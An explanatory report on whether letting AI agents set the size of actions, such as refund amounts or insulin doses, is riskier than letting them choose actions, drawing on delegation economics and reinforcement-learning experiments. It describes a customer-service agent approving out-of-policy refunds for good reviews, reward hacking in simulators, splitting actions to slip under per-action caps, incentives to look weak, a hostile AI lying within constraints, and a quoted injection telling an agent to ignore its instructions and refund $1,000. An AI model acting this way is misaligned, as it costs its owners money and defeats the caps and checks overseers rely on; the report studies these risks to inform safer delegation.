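# Letting AI Systems Set the Size of an Action, Compared with Letting Them Choose the Action

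## What it means to delegate size and what it means to delegate choice

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built around a large language model, that takes actions on someone's behalf. The people who deploy one can let it choose which action to take, such as renewing a prescription or referring the patient to a doctor. They can instead let it set the size of an action, as when an automated insulin pump calculates a dose, or they can let it do both.

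Whether these two kinds of authority carry different risks is a question in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people want. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, described an aligned agent as one that behaves as its user intends. They noted that alignment gets harder with the number and kinds of things an agent can act with, and with how much room a task leaves for unacceptable outcomes. For example, picking music for someone leaves less room for damage than cleaning their house. Letting a system choose the type of action and letting it set the size both leave more room for unacceptable outcomes, possibly in different ways.

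### One refund, four arrangements

Customer refunds are a convenient example because companies already let software handle them. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists refund approval among the tasks that suit an agent, since it requires judgment about exceptions and context. *Amazon Connect launches Model Context Protocol (MCP) support* (2025), an announcement from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, describes an agent that looks up an order and processes the refund with no human involved. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) reported further additions to the product line.

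Suppose a customer writes that a $120 pair of headphones arrived with a cracked case. The company could divide the decision in four ways.

| | People fix the size | The agent sets the size |
|---|---|---|
| **People fix the type** | A company rule grants $120 for any damaged pair, and software pays it out | The company has decided to refund, and the agent works out how much the crack is worth |
| **The agent picks the type** | The agent picks one of three: refund $120, send a replacement, refer the case to a person | The agent decides whether to refund, replace or refer, and names the sum |

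Action type is the kind of thing the agent does, such as refund, replace or refer. Action size is how much of it the agent does, measured here in dollars, though in other settings the unit may be units of insulin, degrees of movement or breadth of access to a company's files. An agent that picks only the type chooses from a menu, a fixed list of permitted actions whose sizes are already set. An agent can also have authority over size alone, though this is less familiar. AWS's *Amazon Connect enhances its agent assistance capabilities* (2025) describes software that calculates the refund amount while it guides a human representative through a return.

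Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains agents by rewarding them, have a formal version of the split. Masson, Ranchod and Konidaris (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning with Parameterized Actions*, wrote an action as a pair (a, x), where a is one of a finite set of distinct actions and x is the numbers that go with it. A soccer robot can kick, pass or run, and a kick needs a target and a force. The agent's policy, its rule for acting in a situation s, then has two factors:

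π(a, x | s) = πᵈ(a | s) · πᵃ(x | s)

The factor πᵈ is the probability that the agent picks action a, and the factor πᵃ is the probability that it then picks the numbers x. People can keep control of either factor. Masson and colleagues show that if people fix πᵃ, the agent faces an ordinary choice among distinct actions, in which the consequences of each action are an average over the sizes that the fixed rule would produce. The two kinds of authority can be separated formally, but they interact, because whether "refund" is a good pick depends on who will set the amount.

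Letting a system set the size of its actions can improve its performance. Masson and colleagues trained a simulated striker to score against a goalkeeper. When the striker learned only which action to take, with the sizes left at their starting values, it scored about 20% of the time. When it alternated between learning actions and learning sizes, it scored roughly 35% of the time, although another method, which searched over both at once, reached only 15%. The starting values were untuned, so the gap probably overstates how much performance anyone would lose by fixing the sizes at sensible values. The scoring rate also measures only performance, so it doesn't show whether a system is aligned.

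### Limits and objectives

AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore*, a tutorial for developers, builds a refund tool whose only input is a whole number of dollars, chosen by the agent. A gateway between the agent and the tool applies a one-line rule that permits refunds under $1,000, so a request for $500 goes through and a request for $2,000 fails. This threshold is a per-action cap, a limit on the size of any single action.

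It is also a hard limit, because a system outside the AI model enforces it and the model cannot change it. Telling the model to keep refunds below $1,000 would set an instructed limit, which holds only as long as the model complies. OpenAI's guide illustrates the danger with a message in which a customer tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions and refund $1,000. A post on the AWS Security Blog recommends a single checkpoint outside the model for a similar reason. But the checkpoint controls only the traffic that passes through it, so an agent with another route to the payment system would face no cap.

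A per-action cap doesn't limit the total. Ten refunds of $900 each satisfy the tutorial's rule and cost $9,000. Preventing this requires a cumulative cap, which limits the total over a period or a task. AWS's *Temporal policies* documents rules that can add up amounts across a session (a series of requests under one identifier) over a window of at most 24 hours. The program calling the gateway supplies the identifier, and a new session starts a new count, so even a hard cap of this kind doesn't limit the total across sessions.

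Permissions often limit both the type of action and its size. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) proposes "delegation envelopes", which are regions of action that an institution authorizes in advance. In its example, a travel agent program may rebook a flight on its own if the trip is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. The first two conditions limit the kind of booking, and the third limits the size of the fare increase. The paper is conceptual and does not test how well such envelopes work.

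These limits would matter less if agents reliably pursued what their owners intend. Designers can seldom write down everything they want, so they train or tell a system to pursue a proxy objective, a measurable goal that may differ from what people want. Leike and colleagues gave the example of BLEU, a standard score for machine translation that measures quality poorly and produces degenerate results when a system optimizes it directly. Misalignment is the resulting gap between the goal a system pursues and the goal people have for it.

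*AI Failures Happen When No One is Looking* (Todd) retells a CNBC report in which a customer service agent approved a refund outside company policy and the customer left a good review. The agent, built to get good reviews, went on approving refunds for weeks before anyone caught it. *How to tackle agentic drift and build trust at scale* (Amla, 2026) describes what appears to be the same case. Todd's account is secondhand, but it is plausible that an agent would give refunds to get good reviews, and it could do so with either kind of authority. An agent choosing from a menu of actions would pick "refund" too often, and one that controlled the amount would also have reason to refund too much.

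### Why the line is not sharp

A "dial" is any size that an agent can adjust. Dividing a dial into steps turns it into a menu. The refund tool in the AWS tutorial accepts only whole dollars, so its dial is already a menu of 999 positive amounts under the cap. A company could limit the tool to multiples of $100, up to $900, and describe the agent as choosing among nine actions. The largest possible refund would fall only from $999 to $900, but the dial would have a lower resolution, meaning that the agent could adjust the size less finely.

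The conversion also works in the other direction. If a menu holds both "refund $50" and "refund $900", an agent that picks from it is setting a size, even if its permission is described as a choice of action. Engineers convert in both directions when they train agents. *Parametrized Deep Q-Networks Learning* (2018) describes two straightforward ways to handle a mixture of actions and numbers: approximate it with a finite list, or relax it into one continuous range. *ReLAX* (2021) objects that both make the problem considerably more complex, but this objection concerns how hard the agent is to train and doesn't affect the equivalence. *Hybrid Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning in Parameterized Action Space* (2019) treats an action with no adjustable size as having only one possible size. Every action then has a size, and pure choice is the special case in which none of the sizes can be adjusted.

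Masson and colleagues moved part of a decision from size to choice. Their striker originally had one shooting action with an adjustable aim along the goal line. The best aim is never straight at the goalkeeper, so a good policy has to jump from one side to the other as the keeper moves, which is awkward for a smooth function to represent. They therefore split the action into "shoot left" and "shoot right". The striker then had to choose a side as well as an aim, but the ball could still go to the same places.

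The way a permission is described is therefore weak evidence about its risk. For example, "the agent only picks from a list" could describe a list of three harmless options or one that includes a $50,000 refund.

### What may still set size apart

Some differences survive the conversion, because a dial cut into steps keeps features that a list of unlike actions lacks.

Sizes can be ranked, and the distances between them can be measured. An agent that refunds $125 when $120 was due has made a small error, and one that refunds $600 has made a large error in the same direction. There is no comparable measure of how far "replace" is from "refer to a person". Distances let people state how biased an agent is, average its errors and correct it by degrees, but they are meaningful only within one type of action. Refunding 500 dollars is very different from deleting 500 customer records. As *HyAR*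 (2021) points out, the same number can mean quite different things when attached to different actions, and the action has to be chosen before the number means anything.

Harm can also grow faster than size. A $50 overpayment reduces the profit on one sale, while a $500,000 overpayment might leave a small company unable to pay its staff, which is more than ten thousand times as harmful. OpenAI's guide reflects this by advising human oversight for large refunds in particular. Armesto and Kolb's formal definition similarly requires the system to be more confident that an action is authorized when the action is more severe. But an action can be severe even if its size can't vary. The same passage of OpenAI's guide also lists canceling a customer's order as a high-risk action.

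Small actions can add up to a large total. An agent that overpays by $4 on each of 100,000 refunds costs its owner $400,000, and a reviewer would not notice any single payment. HKU SPACE's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a repost of an AWS article, describes an agent that executes dozens of trades in a loop although its total exposure has already passed the risk limit. Each trade would pass a check applied to one request at a time. An agent can also deliberately reach a large total through many actions that are each small enough to pass, which this report calls splitting. Combinations of different types of action can go wrong as well. Armesto and Kolb mention an institution that lets a person draft a payment or approve one, but never both in the same workflow. Amounts of money can be added up, but someone has to foresee a bad combination of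 types and write a rule against it.

Finally, a number is easy to cap. In the AWS tutorial, one inequality rules out every refund of $1,000 or more, including amounts that nobody thought of. A menu of permitted actions can be an equally hard limit on types, since the tutorial's gateway refuses any action that no rule permits. But people can reduce a refund from $900 to $200 and keep most of its usefulness, while they cannot permit one fifth of a canceled order. *Towards Selection as Power* (2026) argues that even a well-aligned agent can sway outcomes by leaving alternatives out or by framing the ones it presents, and a cap on amounts does not prevent that. How well a cap works also depends on how closely the number it limits tracks the harm people care about.

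### Three hypotheses

These features pull in different directions, and they support three rival expectations about real systems.

The capping hypothesis is that delegating the size of an action is safer than delegating the choice of action. If people choose the type of action and a hard limit bounds its size, a misaligned agent's error is limited and people can measure it. Evidence for the hypothesis would be cases in which caps held and contained the damage from a badly chosen size, while agents confined to a menu of actions did serious harm by picking the wrong one.

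The no-ceiling hypothesis is that delegating size is more dangerous than delegating choice. If a system chooses from a fixed list of actions, people can inspect the worst one beforehand. But an amount has no natural limit, so an error in it can be as large as the machinery allows, and modest errors can accumulate unnoticed. This hypothesis could be right about amounts without caps, and the capping hypothesis about amounts with them. They conflict over whether, in practice, people put the caps in the right place, count totals as well as single actions, and keep the system from changing the caps.

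The exposure hypothesis is that letting an agent set sizes rather than choose actions affects risk only by changing the agent's exposure, the greatest total harm its permissions allow. On this view, two equally misaligned agents that can each pay out at most $5,000 a day are equally risky, even if one sets amounts and the other picks from a menu. Apparent differences between size and choice would then come from comparing a large permission with a small one. The hypothesis is hard to test across unlike actions, because someone must first decide how many dollars of refunds equal one wrongly closed account. It would be false if agents with the same exposure misbehaved more often, or in ways harder to notice, when they set sizes than when they chose actions.

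Little published work addresses this question directly. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) classifies delegated tasks by eleven characteristics, including criticality, cost and reversibility, but not the size of the action. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. It models the decision to delegate as a balance of how well the agent's values match those of the person delegating, how accurate its beliefs are, and its reach, meaning the acts available to it. It proves that handing over every possible decision requires near-perfect alignment, whereas handing over a particular kind of decision can be sensible even when the agent is considerably misaligned. In this framework, a $50 refund and a $5,000 refund are two acts with different consequences, so setting the size of an action has no special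 status, much as the exposure hypothesis holds. That is a modeling choice, and the paper does not test it against the alternative. Evidence on the three hypotheses therefore has to come from economic models that cap a biased agent, experiments in which software sets its own stakes, and brokerage, medicine and aviation, where engineers have had to decide how much an automatic system may do.

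## An economic model of capping a biased agent

The delegation problem is economists' standard model of how much freedom to give someone else. Bengt Holmström introduced it in 1977 and set it out in *On The Theory of Delegation*. A principal, such as a company, hands a decision to an agent that knows more about the case but wants something slightly different. The principal cannot see the facts of the case, called the state of the world, so it cannot simply order the right action. It also cannot pay the agent for good results or fine it for bad ones. It can only restrict the set of actions the agent may choose from. A wide set lets the agent use what it knows, but also follow its own preferences.

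In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) showed that the best set of sizes to permit is a single interval when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. If the agent always wants more than the principal, only the top of the interval restrains it, so the interval amounts to a per-action cap. According to Kleiner (2025), in *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World*, economists have used this result to explain why managers face spending caps and trade agreements set maximum tariffs.

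The agent's bias, b, is the fixed amount by which its preferred size exceeds the principal's. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) gives a condition under which a cap is the best restriction on such an agent. The condition is that f′(θ)/f(θ) stays above −1/b, where f(θ) is the probability density of the state θ. This means that high states must not become rare too quickly, and a smaller bias makes the condition easier to satisfy. The best cap is then the size the principal would pick if it knew only that the agent wanted at least that much.

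### The best cap on a refund

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, apply the model to AI agents whose preferences may differ from those of the people using them. The cap can represent a limit on spending, tool use or authorization. The right size of the action, θ, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the agent takes an action of size a, the human loses (a − θ)² and the agent loses (a − θ − b)², where b is the agent's bias. An unrestricted agent therefore picks θ + b, and an agent under a cap c picks the smaller of θ + b and c.

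Suppose that a company owes customers refunds of between $0 and $1,000, with every amount equally likely, and that its agent wants to pay $250 more than is due. In units of $1,000, b is 0.25. When the amount due is below c − b, the cap doesn't bind, the agent overpays by b and the company loses b². When the amount due is higher, the agent pays c. The expected loss is

L(c) = b²(c − b) + ∫ (c − θ)² dθ, with θ running from c − b to 1
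  = b²c + (1 − c)³/3 − 2b³/3

The derivative of the expected loss with respect to c is b² − (1 − c)², which is zero at c = 1 − b. Ball and Gao's rule gives the same cap, because it binds when the amount due is between 1 − 2b and 1, and those amounts average 1 − b. With this cap, the expected loss is b² − 4b³/3.

The best cap for the refund agent is $750. The table compares it with other arrangements. The typical error is the square root of the expected loss, converted to dollars.

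| What the agent may pay | Expected loss | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Any amount | 0.0625 | $250 |
| Any amount up to $750 | 0.042 | $204 |
| Any amount up to $500 | 0.0625 | $250 |
| $500 every time | 0.083 | $289 |
| Either $250 or $750 | 0.052 | $228 |
| Either $312.50 or $687.50 (the best pair) | 0.048 | $219 |

The best cap removes a third of the loss. Three quarters of the remaining loss comes from refunds to customers who were owed less than $500. The cap never affects these refunds, so the agent overpays by the full $250, even when the customer is owed nothing. A cap limits the size of an action, which can be small even when the error is large. A cap that is too low also causes losses. A $500 cap causes as much loss as no cap, because the agent can't pay the full amount to customers who are owed more.

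The menu of $250 and $750 has a higher expected loss than the cap, although its largest refund is the same. If $300 is due, the agent wants to pay $550, which is closer to $750 than to $250, so it overpays by $450. With a free choice of amounts up to $750, it would never overpay by more than $250. The menu's higher loss is slight evidence against the exposure hypothesis, since the menu permits no greater harm than the cap does. Part of the difference comes from having only two amounts to choose from, which would raise the expected loss even for an unbiased agent.

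Making the available sizes coarser increases the expected loss. If the company forbids a range of sizes of width g in the middle of the interval, an agent that wanted a size in that range moves down to its lower edge half the time and up to its upper edge the other half. The average error is still b, but the errors are more spread out, so the expected loss in those cases rises from b² to b² + g²/12. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* (Tanner, 2018) uses this increase in spread to explain why an interval is better than a set with gaps. For refunds in steps of $100, the extra loss is less than 0.001. Restricting the agent to fine steps therefore makes little difference, although restricting it to two options does matter.

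The usefulness of a cap also depends on how biased the agent is. At b = 0.05, the best cap only reduces the expected loss from 0.0025 to 0.0023. At b = 0.5, the best cap is $500. Without a cap, the agent would pay at least $500 in every case, so with the cap it always pays exactly $500. The expected loss is 0.083, the same as if the company had fixed the refund at $500, and the company no longer benefits from the agent's information about what each customer is owed. Larger biases give the same result.

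### Options that cannot be trimmed

A principal can use a cap to limit the size of a refund, but can only permit or forbid an action that has no adjustable size, such as canceling an order.

Armstrong and Vickers (2010), in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, study an agent that picks one project from those that happen to be available. The principal can check the features of the chosen project but doesn't know what else the agent could have chosen. Their interest began with merger control, according to the 2008 draft. Suppose one merger would raise a firm's profits by $10 million and cost consumers $2 million, while another would raise profits by $6 million and benefit consumers by $4 million. A regulator that approves any merger with a positive combined effect on profits and consumers will get the first, worth $8 million overall, because the firm prefers it. If the regulator forbids mergers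 that hurt consumers, the firm will propose the second, worth $10 million. But if only the first merger is possible, forbidding it loses the $8 million gain.

Armstrong and Vickers prove that the best list of permitted projects leaves out some that the principal would like, provided the agent sometimes has more than one available. This extra strictness is greater for projects that benefit the agent more. They also find a counterpart to Holmström's result, known as the ally principle, that an agent with preferences closer to the principal's should get more discretion. In their model, the more weight the principal puts on the agent's interests, the larger the share of projects it should permit.

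Excluding good projects from the list loses their value, but that doesn't mean size is safer to delegate. The best list in this model contains no project that leaves the principal worse off than doing nothing, while the capped refund agent overpays three quarters of the time. A list gives this protection only if the principal can measure what each project is worth to both sides once the agent has picked it, which is hard when, say, a software agent is choosing which files to delete.

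### When nobody knows the bias

The $750 cap depends on knowing that the agent wants to overpay by $250. People rarely know an AI system's bias that precisely, and asking the system to choose its own cap doesn't help. The company wants tighter caps for more biased agents, but those agents want to pay more and would choose looser ones.

For squared losses, Bergemann and colleagues prove that a single cap does at least as well as any choice of permitted sets, as long as no possible bias is too large. If the bias has mean b̄ and variance σ², the best cap is 1 − √(b̄² + σ²). Tanner reaches a similar conclusion for losses that grow steeply enough with the size of the error. When losses grow more gently, the principal can gain by offering a choice between a moderate range and a set that includes more extreme sizes but has a gap in the middle. The less biased agents take the set with the gap, because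 they still have a use for its low sizes. If caps depend on tested capability and are looser for systems that look weaker, systems have a reason to look weak.

If the refund agent's bias is equally likely to be $100 or $400, the average is still $250, but the best cap falls from $750 to about $708 and the expected loss rises from 0.042 to 0.047. Without a cap, the loss would rise from 0.0625 to 0.085, so the cap prevents most of the increase caused by uncertainty about the bias. When the average bias is high, uncertainty can even lower the expected loss. Under the best cap for each, an agent whose bias is known to be $400 has an expected loss of 0.075, while one whose bias is equally likely to be $300 or $500 has an expected loss of 0.073. This is because the cap restrains the agent if its bias is $500 but still leaves it some useful freedom if its bias is $300.

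Being able to cap a system affects which systems people would want to build. Bergemann and colleagues treat the spread of possible biases as a measure of interpretability, or how well people understand a system's goals. They consider training methods that reduce the average bias but leave designers less certain about the bias that remains. In their numerical example, a designer who cannot cap the system picks a method with an average bias of about 0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.11. A designer who can cap it picks one with an average of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.20. Without a cap, the expected loss is about 0.116 for the second system and 0.106 for the first, so a company that relied on a cap and then lost it would be worse off than one that had never planned on one.

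### An AI that may be hostile

A cap protects much less well against an agent that tries to do damage than against a biased agent, which still aims to pay only slightly more than the amount due. If it could pay anything from $0 to $750, the damaging agent would pay $750 when little was due and nothing when a lot was due. The expected loss would be about 0.44, ten times the loss from the biased agent under the same cap. Fixing every refund at $500 would keep the loss at 0.083 whatever the agent's goal.

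In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) model a designer who must decide which patients get a risky treatment, using reports from an AI that may be fully aligned or fully hostile. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and not treating is worth 0. The designer gives the AI some information about the patients, and the AI reports how that information relates to the need for treatment. A hostile AI can lie, but its report must agree with what the designer already knows, or the designer would catch the lie.

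In one example, 40% of patients need the treatment, and the AI learns of a trait that splits patients into groups of 40% and 60%. At best, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, the AI reports this, and the average payoff is 0.4 per patient. At worst, the AI reports that two thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. This matches the known total of 40%, so the designer treats the entire larger group, none of whom need it, and the average payoff is −0.6. Without the AI, the designer would treat nobody and get 0.

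The designer can limit the damage by limiting how many patients the AI can influence. If 25% of all patients need treatment and the trait separates 1% of patients from the other 99%, the AI can cause at most 1% to be mistreated. It cannot make a believable case for treating the other 99%, since no more than about a quarter of them could need it. Letting the AI influence more patients improves the best possible result but worsens the worst one. The protection is weaker if half of all patients need treatment, because the AI can then get either the 1% or the 99% treated.

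The AI in this model influences only a yes-or-no choice and never sets a dose. Limiting the number of patients bounds the harm, much as a cap bounds a refund. This fits the exposure hypothesis better than the capping hypothesis, because people can bound the harm from a choice by limiting how often an AI makes it.

### How much rests on the assumptions

Bergemann and colleagues call their setting "certainly oversimplified", and some of the simplifications affect the answer.

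The model assumes that the bias is never negative. A refund agent trained to cut costs would underpay, and a $750 cap wouldn't prevent that. If the bias is $250 in an unknown direction, the company can add a floor and permit only refunds between $250 and $750. The floor doesn't affect an agent that overpays, because it would never pay less than $250 anyway, and the cap doesn't affect an agent that underpays, because it would never pay more than $750. The expected loss is 0.042 in either case. A company that doesn't know the direction of the bias can therefore do as well as one that does, but only if it sets both a cap and a floor.

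Squared losses grow smoothly with the size of the error and are the same for overpaying and underpaying by the same amount. Real harm can instead jump sharply at a threshold. If any refund above $600 would bankrupt the company, the cap should be $600 or lower, however small the agent's bias. Caps suit this kind of harm well because it depends on the amount paid, not on how far that amount is from what was due.

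The advantage of a cap over a menu also depends on which amounts are likely to be due. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives an example in which the right size is either 0.4 or 0.9, with equal probability, and the agent wants 0.1 more. A menu of exactly those two sizes gives the right result every time, because the agent's bias is too small to make it choose 0.9 when 0.4 is right. The best cap, 0.9, lets the agent take 0.5 when 0.4 is right, for an expected loss of 0.005. The menu still does better if the right sizes are spread closely around those two values. A menu may therefore suit a company whose customers are nearly always owed either a small fixed fee or the full price.

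Jia finds that a principal who knows only the average state should draw the cap at random and reveal it before the agent acts. Any single cap does badly under some distribution of states, and drawing from several protects against the worst distribution. The agent's bias may also change with the state. Ball and Gao cite a result by Melumad and Shibano that permitting exactly two sizes is best if the bias changes fast enough.

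The model also assumes that the agent knows what refund is due. If it had no idea, it would aim for the average plus its bias and pay $750 every time. The expected loss would be 0.146, well above the 0.083 from fixing the refund at $500. Ball and Gao study an agent that can learn the state at a cost. When the agent's bias is small, the principal should forbid high actions and also those near the one the agent would choose without learning the state, so that guessing becomes less attractive than learning.

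Finally, the model covers a single decision about a single number. Thereze and Vaidya (2026), in *Delegated Contracting*, extend it to a purchasing division that is too willing to spend and negotiates both price and quantity with a supplier. They find that the organization should cap the division's expected spending and leave it free below the cap. With many decisions, small excesses can add up, but the principal can limit the decisions jointly. Kleiner describes a result by Alex Frankel that a joint limit on many independent decisions brings the principal close to its ideal outcome if the bias is constant.

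For example, suppose the refund agent sees 100 claims at once and has a total budget of $50,000, the amount the company expects to owe. It wants to add $250 to every refund, but the budget is too small. Because its losses are squared too, it does best by cutting the same amount from every refund it would like to pay, which cancels the constant bias. The remaining loss comes from the difference between the budget and what the 100 customers are really owed. The expected loss per refund is only about 0.0008, compared with 0.042 under the best per-action cap. But a budget wouldn't stop an agent from favoring some customers over others, because it could pay for their extra refunds by underpaying the rest.

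## Experiments with learning agents that set the strength of their actions

The delegation model takes the agent's bias as given. In reinforcement learning, any bias an agent has comes from the reward its designers chose. In a simulator, researchers can score an agent on both the proxy reward it learns from and a true reward that represents what people want. Reward hacking occurs when an agent earns a high proxy reward in a way that yields a low true reward.

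### Finer steps in a traffic simulator

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early experiment that varied how finely such an agent can set the size of an action. In their traffic simulator, the agent controls a few cars among others that drive the way people do. Its only action is to choose a number for each of its cars that sets how hard the car accelerates or brakes. Pan and colleagues rounded this number to the nearest multiple of a step ε, so that with ε = 0.5 an intended acceleration of 0.7 became 0.5. When they made the steps finer but kept the agent's neural network the same size, the proxy reward stayed roughly level and the true reward fell.

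Rounding hardly changes the largest acceleration available, so the exposure hypothesis would predict little difference. The result is evidence against that hypothesis and against the refund model, in which finer steps slightly help the principal. But it comes from one comparison in one simulator. It is also puzzling that the proxy reward stayed level, because it should have risen if finer control had made the agent better at exploiting the proxy. The test varied only the resolution. A test of caps would keep the steps fixed and lower the largest permitted acceleration.

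A cap might not have helped with the best-known failure in this simulator. People want short commutes, but one proxy rewards high average speed. Small networks learned to merge a car from the on-ramp, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. The highway cars greatly outnumbered it and no longer had to slow down, so average speed rose. The average commute also got longer, because the stopped car's passengers were stuck. Any cap on acceleration would allow this, since holding a car still takes an acceleration of zero. Although the agent set only the acceleration, it had in effect chosen whether the car merged.

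Pan and colleagues tested nine proxy rewards in four simulators, mainly by making the networks larger. Five led to misalignment, meaning that the true reward dropped. In four of those cases, the agent's behavior also changed suddenly, which they call a phase transition.

| Simulator | What the agent controls | Proxies that led to misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | How hard each car accelerates or brakes | 3 of 4 |
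| Blood glucose | How much insulin to give every five minutes | 1 of 1 |
| COVID response | Whether to raise, lower or keep the level of restrictions | 1 of 2 |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | Which of 18 moves to make | 0 of 2 |

Agents became misaligned under four of the five proxies in tasks where they set the size of an action, and under one of the four in tasks where they chose from a menu. The tasks and proxies differ too much for a fair comparison, though these counts appear to support the no-ceiling hypothesis. One Riverraid proxy rewarded the plane for surviving without shooting. A plane that survives longer also passes more checkpoints and scores more points, so this proxy conflicted little with the true reward. Under the other Riverraid proxy, the true reward eventually fell when the agent trained for longer. In the COVID task, the agent chooses from a menu but sets a size indirectly,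 since its repeated choices move the restrictions up and down through five stages.

### Insulin doses that were slightly wrong

In the glucose simulator, the proxy was a medical measure of the patient's risk, and the true reward was the cost of treatment, which might be the main concern of a patient with little money. Larger networks reduced the risk but gave more insulin, which raised the total cost. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency room visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit would pay for about 4,200 units. The larger networks must therefore have used a lot of insulin for a small reduction in risk. Many patients would accept that trade, and the result is misalignment only if the goal is to reduce cost.

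*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses the same simulator with the goals reversed, so that the proxy favors saving money on insulin and the true reward is health. The agent now gives too little insulin. One policy in the paper gives only slightly less per dose than a sensible baseline policy, yet leaves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A cap on each dose would not prevent this error, which consists of many small shortfalls.

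The results of their attempts to prevent the problem support the same conclusion. The baseline policy had a true reward of about −73,000, and an agent trained on the proxy alone fell to −599,000. Penalizing the agent at each decision for departing from the baseline's doses raised the true reward only to about the baseline's level. Penalizing departures from the baseline's overall pattern of doses and glucose levels raised it to about −48,000, close to the −43,000 of an agent trained on the true reward.

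### Why agents go to the limit

Agents that are free to choose any strength often use only the largest. In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) trained simulated bodies to walk, run, balance a pole or spin an object, on tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection. Learning algorithms usually draw the force on each joint from a bell curve, which allows any strength up to a limit. Seyde and colleagues replaced the bell curve with a weighted coin flip between full force in one direction and full force in the other. With four quite different algorithms, the coin-flip agents generally performed about as well as the bell-curve agents.

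The free agents had mostly learned the same behavior, with most of their forces near one extreme or the other on the spinning, walking and four-legged running tasks. Engineers call this bang-bang control. Seyde and colleagues also trained coin-flip agents to imitate free ones, which worked well on every task they tried except controlling a humanoid. Among the other exceptions, one algorithm's coin-flip agent did badly at spinning an object, possibly because it had to learn from images.

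The explanation comes from control theory. Over a short moment, a force changes a body's motion in proportion to its strength. Let k be the value to the agent of one more unit of force, counting later effects, and let c(a) be the cost of using force a. If the limit is M, the agent should choose the a between −M and M that maximizes

k·a − c(a)

If there is no penalty for using force, this is a straight line with its highest point at one end, so the agent should use full force in the direction given by the sign of k. If each unit of force carries a fixed penalty w, the line bends at zero, and the agent should use full force when a unit is worth more than w and none when it is worth less. If the penalty is w·a², each additional unit adds a larger penalty than the last, and the best force is k/(2w), unless that exceeds the limit.

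Suppose a unit of force is worth 3. The best force depends on the cost and the limit as follows.

| Cost of force a | Best force with a limit of 10 | Best force with a limit of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 20 |
| 1 per unit | 10 | 20 |
| 4 per unit | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25a² | 6 | 6 |

When larger actions carry no penalty, whoever sets the limit effectively sets the size, and the agent only chooses a direction. Raising the limit from 10 to 20 doubles the size of every action, even though the agent hasn't changed. The refund agent with a bias of $500 likewise always paid exactly the cap. People should expect an agent like this to use the capped size every time, rather than think of the cap as a safety margin it will seldom reach. The capping hypothesis can still hold if people choose a cap they would be content to see used constantly.

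An agent that can choose only between two extremes can still produce sizes in between by switching between them. If a motor pushes forward at full force 80% of the time and backward at full force 20% of the time, the average push is 60% of full force forward. The agents act 40 to 100 times a second, and the mass of the simulated bodies smooths out the switching. This works only if opposite actions cancel, which is not true of payments to different customers, for example, since paying one customer $1,000 too much does not make up for paying another $1,000 too little.

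Penalizing large actions does bring back intermediate sizes. In one pole-balancing task that rewards gentle control, the free agent used full force to swing the pole up and almost none to hold it there, while the coin-flip agent kept using more force than it needed. An impact penalty can work in this way. But penalties can also interfere with learning. When Seyde and colleagues made rewards rare and added a quadratic penalty on force, the free agents learned to save effort and never found the reward. The coin-flip agents, which couldn't save effort, solved the tasks.

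### How far simulated robots are a guide

The argument for extreme actions holds only if the benefit grows in proportion to the size of the action and larger actions have few drawbacks. The second condition often fails for real robots, because abrupt, full-force movements use energy and wear out the machinery, as Seyde and colleagues point out.

Even in simulation, agents often choose extreme actions, but not always. *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the share of actions above 95% of the limit for two learning methods on nine tasks. Fourteen of the eighteen figures lie between 10% and 40%. The lowest and the highest, 0.7% and 92.3%, both come from steering a humanoid through the same maze, so the learning method can matter as much as the task. More force also doesn't always help an agent that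 already uses extremes. *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC* (2026) describes a standard agent that already reached about 97% of full strength on a task suited to bang-bang control. Changing the training to push it closer to the limit lowered its return, because the hard part was knowing when to switch direction.

Other agents set a number that has a correct value. In *Reinforcement Learning for Micro-Level Claims Reserving* (2026), an agent revises an insurer's estimate of what it still owes on each claim. After training, the agent rarely reached the limits on its adjustments, presumably because an estimate can be too high as well as too low. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) covers walking robots whose agents set how far each joint moves. It notes that designers sometimes allow a much wider range than a trained agent ever uses.

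The pattern to expect from a refund agent, for example, therefore depends on its reward. If its designers reward it for matching the amount due, overpaying lowers its reward and the cap will seldom limit what it pays. If they reward it for good reviews, and a larger refund always makes a good review more likely, it should pay the maximum allowed. These predictions apply to agents that have thoroughly optimized their reward. A language model that names an amount without any training on the consequences might follow neither pattern.

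Letting a system choose the size of its actions can also be valuable in ways that people don't foresee. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Libratus, a poker program, beat champion players in 2017 partly by making much larger bets than top players then used. A cap based on customary bets would have ruled out that strategy.

### Later work on resolution, limits and reward hacking

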